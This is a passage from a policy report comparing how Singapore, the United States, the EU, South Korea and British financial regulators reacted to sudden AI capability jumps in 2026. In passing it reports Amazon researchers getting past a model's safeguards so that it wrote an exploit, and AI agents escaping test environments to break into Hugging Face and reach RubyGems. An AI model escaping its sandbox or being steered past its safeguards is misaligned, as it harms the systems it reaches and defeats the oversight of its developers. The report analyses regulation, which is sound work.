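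The framework affects these developers mainly through their customers. IMDA advises companies to settle responsibilities in their contracts with suppliers, to ask what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to restrict the agent's use if the answers are poor. A large bank may get what it asks for, but a small shop will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Neither is likely to learn about a dangerous ability in a model that the developer hasn't released.

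The cybersecurity code is legally binding, but it has the same limit. The government can use it to make a power company repair its systems, but not to make Anthropic or OpenAI report what a new model can do.

K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that "we are all now dependent on these major tech companies". He had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others to ask for immediate transparency and early warning of incidents, as AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reported. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026) reported that the companies generally showed "an attitude of cooperation". Japan's AI Act had also relied on companies to cooperate, and some did not.

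## Voluntary commitments and emergency orders in the United States

Singapore could only ask developers to cooperate, but most of those developers are American, so the US government can put far more pressure on them. Until 2026 it relied mostly on guidance and voluntary commitments, and Congress had given no agency explicit authority over the release of frontier models. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department and then shut off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

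### Guidance and promises from 2023

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance to help organisations identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI, with fairness, security and accountability among its aims. It was published two months after ChatGPT's release, too soon to be a response to it. NIST added a supplement, or profile, on generative AI in July 2024, about twenty months after ChatGPT's release and slightly later than Japan and Singapore published theirs.

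The White House acted sooner by asking companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT and four months after GPT-4, seven companies made eight commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). These included having people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), sharing information about dangers with governments and each other, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

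The July text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. A company behind the leaders could therefore sign without having any model that the commitments covered. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it rises as each company's models improve.

To check what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues then split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a point only if the company had published enough evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

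The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of them may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so a zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected.

High scores are also weak evidence that the promises changed anything. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they made no models of that kind. Every company reported what its models could do, but such reports also help to advertise the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House had set up no way to monitor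 compliance, so nobody can measure the uptake lag.

Companies scored low on sharing non-public information with the government, which directly affects how soon a government notices a capability jump. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. Both had signed agreements letting the government's testing body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their models. CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Google and Microsoft had promised to share information with governments almost three years earlier.

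### The June order

President Biden's 2023 executive order made some safety reporting mandatory, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. PPC Land noted that Trump's own order of June 2026 closely resembled the requirement he had abolished, except that companies' participation was now voluntary.

The unveiling of Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed the Trump administration's mind, and Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but abruptly postponed it. Officials had spent weeks arguing over how strict and how mandatory the programme should be.

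The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. If the model passes a threshold, the agency's director designates it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
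3. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who can use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Because designation depends on hacking ability, a sudden gain in a model's knowledge of biological weapons would not by itself bring the model under the review.

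### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before, but they were alarmed by a separate finding from Amazon researchers, who had got past the safeguards with a certain kind of prompt. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them.

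The letter of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

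Whether there was an emergency is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. This is a serious objection, since blocking Fable does little to stop an attacker who can use an older model. But Anthropic had an interest in the result and chose the comparisons. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

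During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access to Fable returned on 1 July.

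The letter therefore changed a company's behavior within hours and led to new safeguards within three weeks. No guideline described so far has a documented effect of that kind.

### Why one letter was enough

US export law lets the Commerce Department restrict what companies send abroad. The department can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export a particular item, without first consulting the public or publishing a rule. It can also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

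It is less clear that the law covers access to a chatbot. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the difficulties. The regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A person who types a question into Fable also never sees its weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has "released" the technology to them. Regulators had previously treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

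The department could answer that foreign laboratories copy models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own on the replies. According to the essay, this probably would not be enough, because export rules on software don't treat the possibility of laborious copying as a release. The firm Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to examine the theory while the order was in force.

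Americans also lost access, although the letter applied only to foreigners. A company that builds a nationality check could keep serving Americans after a similar letter, including any who are criminals. Export control may therefore work less well as an emergency measure the second time.

### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, thirteen days after the letter to Anthropic, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

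OpenAI began the limited release the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with cabinet members and said the company had made many changes. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

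The government had published no standard for either company to meet. The order's 60 days had not run out, and in July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) found that officials had not yet released any procedures, standards or definitions.

### Licensing in practice

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on 26 June, argues that the "voluntary" order had set up an involuntary licensing system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case at greater length. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, as a licensing authority would. Companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

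The administration rejects this. When reporters wrote that it had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone make release decisions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official cited the clause in the June order that rules out licensing. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also denied conducting any oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach".

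The critics are literally right in Anthropic's case. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department announced that the company would no longer need "a license" to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, which means it had needed one until then. The department relied on export law rather than the June order, so the order's clause against licensing did not protect Anthropic.

The OpenAI case is harder to judge. No law required the company to agree. One source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of similar action can't fully explain its decision. But Altman talked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about GPT-5.6 on 24 June, while Lutnick's controls on Anthropic were in force, and both men very likely had those controls in mind.

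Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. But courts can do so only if somebody sues, and a company with a finished model loses sales every week it waits. It will often do better by negotiating than by winning a case a year later, so the legal limit on licensing is weaker in practice than it appears.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

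The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August, but the White House then declined to publish it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, plausibly because a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. But the order does not classify the framework itself. Asked about this, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

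Some of the contents leaked after officials went through the text with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, which anybody can download. During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

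The secrecy may undermine a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they didn't know what the scheme involved. Several senators wrote to ask for details, but the administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

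The review can also come too late to catch some problems. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, but the summer's break-ins happened earlier, during companies' own tests.

### Speed at the expense of predictability

Counted from 8 May, the same starting date as for Japan, the American steps were these:

| Step | Date | Days after 8 May 2026 |
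|---|---|---|
| Executive order on voluntary access | 2 June 2026 | 25 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 limited at the government's request | 26 June 2026 | 49 |
| Voluntary framework finished but unpublished | by 3 August 2026 | 87 |
| Accord with six companies | 29 September 2026 | 144 |
| Outside auditors hired | due 31 December 2026 | 237 |
| Minimum internal standards in place | due 31 January 2027 | 268 |

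Japan's working group first met on day 173. By then the US government had pulled two models from the market, let them back, delayed a third and signed an accord. None of this required a new law. The power to compel was available from the first day because Congress had already created it for other purposes.

A company planning a release in June 2026 could tell from these events that officials disliked something about Fable's safeguards, but not how serious a weakness had to be before they acted. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying the Trump administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it would need.

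Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting the kind of standard that was missing. Their proposal would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on ease of use, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials could still disagree about the total score, but companies would know which criteria they were using.

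Accountability is a separate problem. The public read the letter of 12 June only because Bloomberg published it four days later. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use such discretion to give only one political party early access to a model, or to delay a company that competes with a family investment. These cases are hypothetical, but suspicion about the administration's motives had some basis, because it was already in court over the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

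Both Anthropic and the Center for American Progress want the government to keep the power to stop a release. Anthropic supports a statute that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process. The think tank wants the power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Congress could write such a statute to let officials act on the first day and require them to give reasons within a week, which would not have delayed them on 12 June.

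### The September accord

The White House returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September, when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the first signatories in 2023, did not sign. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

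At first the accord had no deadlines. The government task force that oversees it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on deadlines with the companies in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

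These commitments improve on those made in 2023. Wang and colleagues had recommended that commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them and open to public checking. A company's promise to hire an auditor by New Year's Eve is precise, unlike one to "empower" its safety staff. Five of the six signatories, all but Nvidia, are best known in AI for developing their own models, so the promises suit them better than some of the 2023 promises suited software firms that mostly used other companies' models. An internal team can also watch a company's own tests, which a government review shortly before release cannot do.

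The deadlines are mostly for setting up procedures, and a company could meet all of them without making a model any safer. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are internal to each company, so they may differ among the six. Missing a deadline breaks no federal law, though California's frontier AI law does impose binding duties.

In September, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, an official who reads a worrying audit can either ask the company to fix the problem or look for an existing law to use, as the Commerce Department did in June.

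## Binding AI laws in the European Union and South Korea

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), proposed an AI law in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against developers of frontier models on 2 August 2026, more than five years later. Critics of hard law could cite that gap as strong evidence, but the dates in between support them less well. Europe's rules for general-purpose models came out almost as soon after ChatGPT as the voluntary guidelines of Japan and Singapore. The Commission could also have changed the law's most clearly outdated number without a new law.

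### From proposal to power

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by how people use it. It banned some uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones such as screening job applications, and placed few requirements on the rest. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because one model can write poems, screen applicants and look for flaws in software. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on such models before passing the law, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the legislation.

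| Step | Date | Months from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | 19 before |
| AI Act published, with the new chapter | July 2024 | 19 after |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 26 after |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 after |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 44 after |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | 56 after |
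| Rules for most high-risk uses apply | 2 December 2027 | 60 after |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 | 68 after |

The Act's text lag from ChatGPT was nineteen months, which is respectable next to almost seventeen for Japan's merged guidelines and eighteen for Singapore's framework. But it makes the EU look somewhat faster than it was, because legislators already had a bill and only needed to add to it. The whole law took about 39 months from proposal to publication. A parliament starting from nothing in November 2022 would probably not have finished by July 2024.

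The power to compel developers took much longer to arrive, so for a year from August 2025 they had duties that nobody could enforce. During that year, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. It also promised leniency to companies that had signed its code of practice. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the office would assume that these companies were acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

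Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos that year and offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model, but the Commission could not have compelled the company to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said companies would have to comply with requests for information and access from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

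### Goals in the law, methods in the code

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 55 of the Act requires their developers to test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers must also adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

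These rules are mostly goal-based but have legal force. The article names one technique, adversarial testing (red-teaming), but leaves most other methods to developers. It applies to a model regardless of the products companies build on it, so it covered agents without amendment, whereas Japan's ministries took fourteen months to add advice on agents to their guidelines. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks developers must address. But a duty to "mitigate" gives an engineer about as little guidance as Japan's ten principles.

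A code of practice supplies the detail of the Act's requirements. A developer can follow the code to show that it complies, or try to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta is the best-known developer that hasn't, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, so the voluntary code still carries some legal weight. METI described the same arrangement of binding goals and advisory methods for kettles and gas appliances.

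Under the code, developers should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They should continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Signatories have also promised to reassess those risks after a serious incident.

Officials can revise the code without a vote in Parliament, so it could change as quickly as a Japanese guideline, but the Commission doesn't seem to have treated revision as urgent. An internal list of its 2026 priorities put codes of practice among the items that could wait, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin wanted regulators to clarify which safeguards they could require. He suggested cutting models off from the internet until their developers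 had fixed safety problems (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

### A threshold that stayed where it was

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic calculations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute would suggest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

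Legislators expected the number to become outdated, so they told the Commission to amend it when necessary, for example if algorithms improved. The Commission would do so through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the law gives it. Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, or six if either asked for more time.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 about updating the threshold. In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April it had still not committed to a change, though dozens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. The European Commission's text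 of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

The procedure takes months rather than years, so it can't explain all of this delay. Changing the number every year would make it harder for a company planning a large training run to know beforehand which duties will apply.

So far the old threshold has probably made the law too broad rather than too weak. As developers train with more computation, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some no longer near the frontier. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to spare their own companies the extra duties. The danger is that the threshold will miss capable models. If developers learn to reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP will need 2 × 10^24 and fall outside the presumption. The Commission could still designate such a model, but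 it would first have to find out about it, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold.

The Act also schedules a yearly review of its list of high-risk uses and regular evaluations of the law (European Commission, 2025). Adding a use to the list has no immediate effect, however, because the rules for these uses don't apply until December 2027.

### Eight months to amend the Act

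The rules for high-risk uses were originally due in August 2026, but the EU has already amended the Act to delay them. The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026, and they were part of the law by 27 July. Amending a statute that covers 27 countries took a little over eight months, compared with the six months that MIC's panel spent on version 1.2 of Japan's guidelines.

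A fixed deadline helped, since legislators knew that the old rules would take effect on 2 August if they did nothing. They were also mostly postponing duties, which tends to meet less resistance from industry than imposing them. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the technical standards and support companies needed were not ready. The original Act had set a date for duties before other bodies had written the details, and that date proved unrealistic.

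Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement gave Brussels more time but did little to solve this problem. That is a fair criticism of the delay, but the amendments also changed the rules themselves. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) also gives the Commission a new power to limit some requirements by delegated act where other product-safety laws already give equivalent protection.

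The high-risk rules were delayed by sixteen months, but the date for enforcing the rules on frontier models did not change. If it had been delayed as well, the Commission would have had no power to question developers about the summer's break-ins.

### What the Commission asked

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers began. The unit that was to evaluate frontier models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

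The Act lets the AI Office demand documents and information, run its own evaluation of a model (with access to the source code if necessary), and require a developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the Office can make the developer withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a company for breaking the rules or ignoring a demand for information.

By 26 August, 24 days after the powers began, it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,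 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail and asked whether the incidents had affected any organisation based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that both companies had replied and that it was assessing their answers.

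The replies are the clearest difference from Japan, where some companies had not cooperated with inquiries that carried no penalty. The threat of a fine may not be why the companies replied, because OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some material earlier. But the AI Office could insist on more than the companies chose to send.

The European Commission has moved more slowly than the United States. The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, while the Commission was still reading answers almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in. But the Commission was following a published procedure under a law written for these models, and companies could look up what it might do next.

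Developers can also fail to tell the Commission about an incident. In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares reported that the Commission admitted OpenAI had not submitted the incident report the Act required. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but in May 2026 nobody could yet punish a company for ignoring it.

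### Whether the Act covers testing

The planned investigations may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is put on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale, and that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also describes research and development before release as outside the law.

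Since the break-ins, the Commission has stressed other parts of the text. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the first large training run. Article 55 supports this by requiring developers to mitigate risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would make little sense if it began only after development had finished.

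In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum that predates the break-ins, Pistillo (2025) offers one way to reconcile these provisions, arguing that the testing exemption ends once a company uses a model within its own business, even if it never sells it. A separate exemption covers models built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On this reading, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a commercial model would not qualify merely because its developer was running experiments on it.

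The answer could therefore differ from one break-in to another:

- **A model already on sale.** The testing exemption covers only the period before release, so it should not apply.
- **An unreleased model that staff use in their work.** Pistillo's reading would bring it under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points the same way, because its exception for purely internal use leaves out models with systemic risk.
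- **An unreleased model used only in tests.** This is the hardest case for the Commission, because the exemption seems to describe it exactly.

In the hardest case, the Commission could argue that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", since the agents reached real systems. But the companies had meant to run simulations, and the phrase fits a planned trial better than an escape. The Commission could also focus on the company instead of the model, because a developer with advanced models on the market already has a duty to assess and reduce risks. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

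This second reply seems stronger, though it stretches a law about models to cover how laboratories work. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively, and a case there would probably take years. Like the American ban on carcinogenic additives, the exemption writes its drafters' assumptions into law. The drafters apparently expected that a model under test would stay inside the test. Broad goals did not prevent the problem, because it lies in the provisions on what the law covers, which the Commission cannot correct by delegated act.

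### South Korea's nine bills

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

On 3 August, 87 days after METR added Mythos to its chart, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues filed the bill that would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the Act has only general provisions on "high-impact" AI, a category based on how people use a system, and lacks an adequate scheme for managing high-risk models and responding to cyber threats. If they are right, South Korea needs to amend the Act to do what the European Commission can do by designating a model under existing law.

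Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues filed the bill on agents on 25 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. It would require companies to define in advance what an agent may do, and to manage the risks of security failures and malfunctions when the agent connects to outside systems. Singapore had recommended similar precautions in January, and Japan in March. The bill came seventeen months after OpenAI released Operator.

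Among the other bills, one would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before they use AI, and another would add decisions about workers' tasks and management to the high-impact category. Two concern labels on AI-generated content, and under one of them companies would no longer have to label an image just because AI had corrected its colours. Another bill would state in law that developers may train AI on non-personal data.

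An Assembly official said the bills responded to problems that had emerged in running a new law. That is partly true, since members noticed agents and high-risk models within seven months of the Act taking effect and proposed specific changes without waiting for a scheduled review. But a bill is easy to file, because ten members can draft one without settling the details that have occupied Japan's working group, such as what level of capability makes a model dangerous. Once a statute is open for revision, legislators also have to divide their attention between urgent safety measures and complaints about photo editing.

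None of the nine bills had passed by 7 August, when two were in a public notice period and seven were before the Assembly's science and technology committee. The bills are good evidence that legislators can notice a change quickly, but they don't yet show that South Korea can change its law quickly. Until a bill passes, it places no duty on a company that runs an agent, while published advice on limiting what agents could do was already available to companies in Singapore and Japan.

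## Financial regulation: principles, sandboxes and crypto exchanges

Most of the AI rules described so far are less than three years old, so there is little evidence of how they hold up. Financial regulators have used goal-based rules for much longer, in an industry that also changes quickly and knows more about its products than officials do. Britain supervised its banks this way before the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2016 it began letting companies test new products under supervision. Japan has rewritten its law on cryptocurrency exchanges several times since one collapsed in 2014.

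### Eleven principles and several thousand pages

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, insurers and brokers, built its rulebook around eleven Principles for Business, which were goal-based rules with legal force. Principle 6, for example, required firms to treat their customers fairly. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, points out that the FSA also had several thousand pages of detailed rules under the principles, and used the principles to interpret those rules.

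If a bank invented a savings product that no detailed rule covered, it had to work out what fairness required, usually in discussion with its supervisors, who would judge the result by the purpose of the fairness principle. A trade association could write guidance and ask the FSA to confirm it. A bank that followed confirmed guidance could cite it in its defence, but the FSA would not punish a bank merely for departing from it. On money laundering, the FSA cut its own rules to two pages and left the detail to an industry group. It also relied heavily on each firm's internal controls, since supervisors could not be present for every decision.

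In April 2007 the FSA published a paper on taking this approach further, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007). It was also replacing its rules on how firms deal with customers. The new rulebook was about half as long, though Investment Executive reported that the FSA would keep the detail wherever European directives required it.

The FSA gave four reasons for preferring principles. It said that detailed rules had failed to stop firms selling people unsuitable products, and that rules about outcomes could adapt better to a fast-changing market. It also said that senior managers and small firms would find principles easier to understand, and that firms facing many detailed rules tended to follow the letter of the rules and forget their purpose. METI later gave the second reason, adaptability, for goal-based regulation of digital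 technology. British politicians also favoured principles because they were competing with New York for financial business, and they advertised London's "light touch".

### What went wrong at Northern Rock

Five months after that paper, the Bank of England had to rescue Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on borrowing from money markets. About eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between the lender's major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

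In March 2008, the FSA's internal auditors published a summary of its failures in supervising Northern Rock. Supervisors had paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened, and their managers had not checked their work properly. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reported that key meetings went unrecorded. The FSA was supposed to monitor the bank on a "close and continuous" basis, but Black found that the monitoring was remote and occasional, so the organisation as a whole believed it was watching the bank far more closely than it was.

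These are faults of supervision. Principles don't require supervisors to wait three years between reviews, and a supervisor with a detailed rulebook could have neglected the bank just as badly. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable but thought it "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation that month.

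A year later Sants was less confident, telling an audience in March 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles" (quoted in Katten's *FSA chief executive signals regulatory sea change*, 2009). By then the FSA was hiring 280 extra staff to expand its supervisory capacity by 30 percent, according to MPA's *FSA gets tough*.

The eleven principles kept the same character throughout. Their wording was broad enough to cover Northern Rock both before and after the crisis, so the rules did not need redrafting and there was almost no text lag. But broad wording did not make officials notice a risk or act on it, and about eighteen months passed between the rescue and Sants's announcement of a different way of supervising.

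### Strict supervision under one principle

Black's best evidence that principles need not mean weak supervision is the FSA's Treating Customers Fairly initiative, which began in 2006 and rested almost entirely on Principle 6. The FSA set six outcomes and required firms to produce data showing that they met them at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale. Firms had to send mystery shoppers to check on their own sales staff.

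Some firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that their products were suitable. The FSA refused, because customers often can't assess a complicated financial product and may be happy with one that is wrong for them. Fake reviews caused a similar problem in METI's example of an online marketplace.

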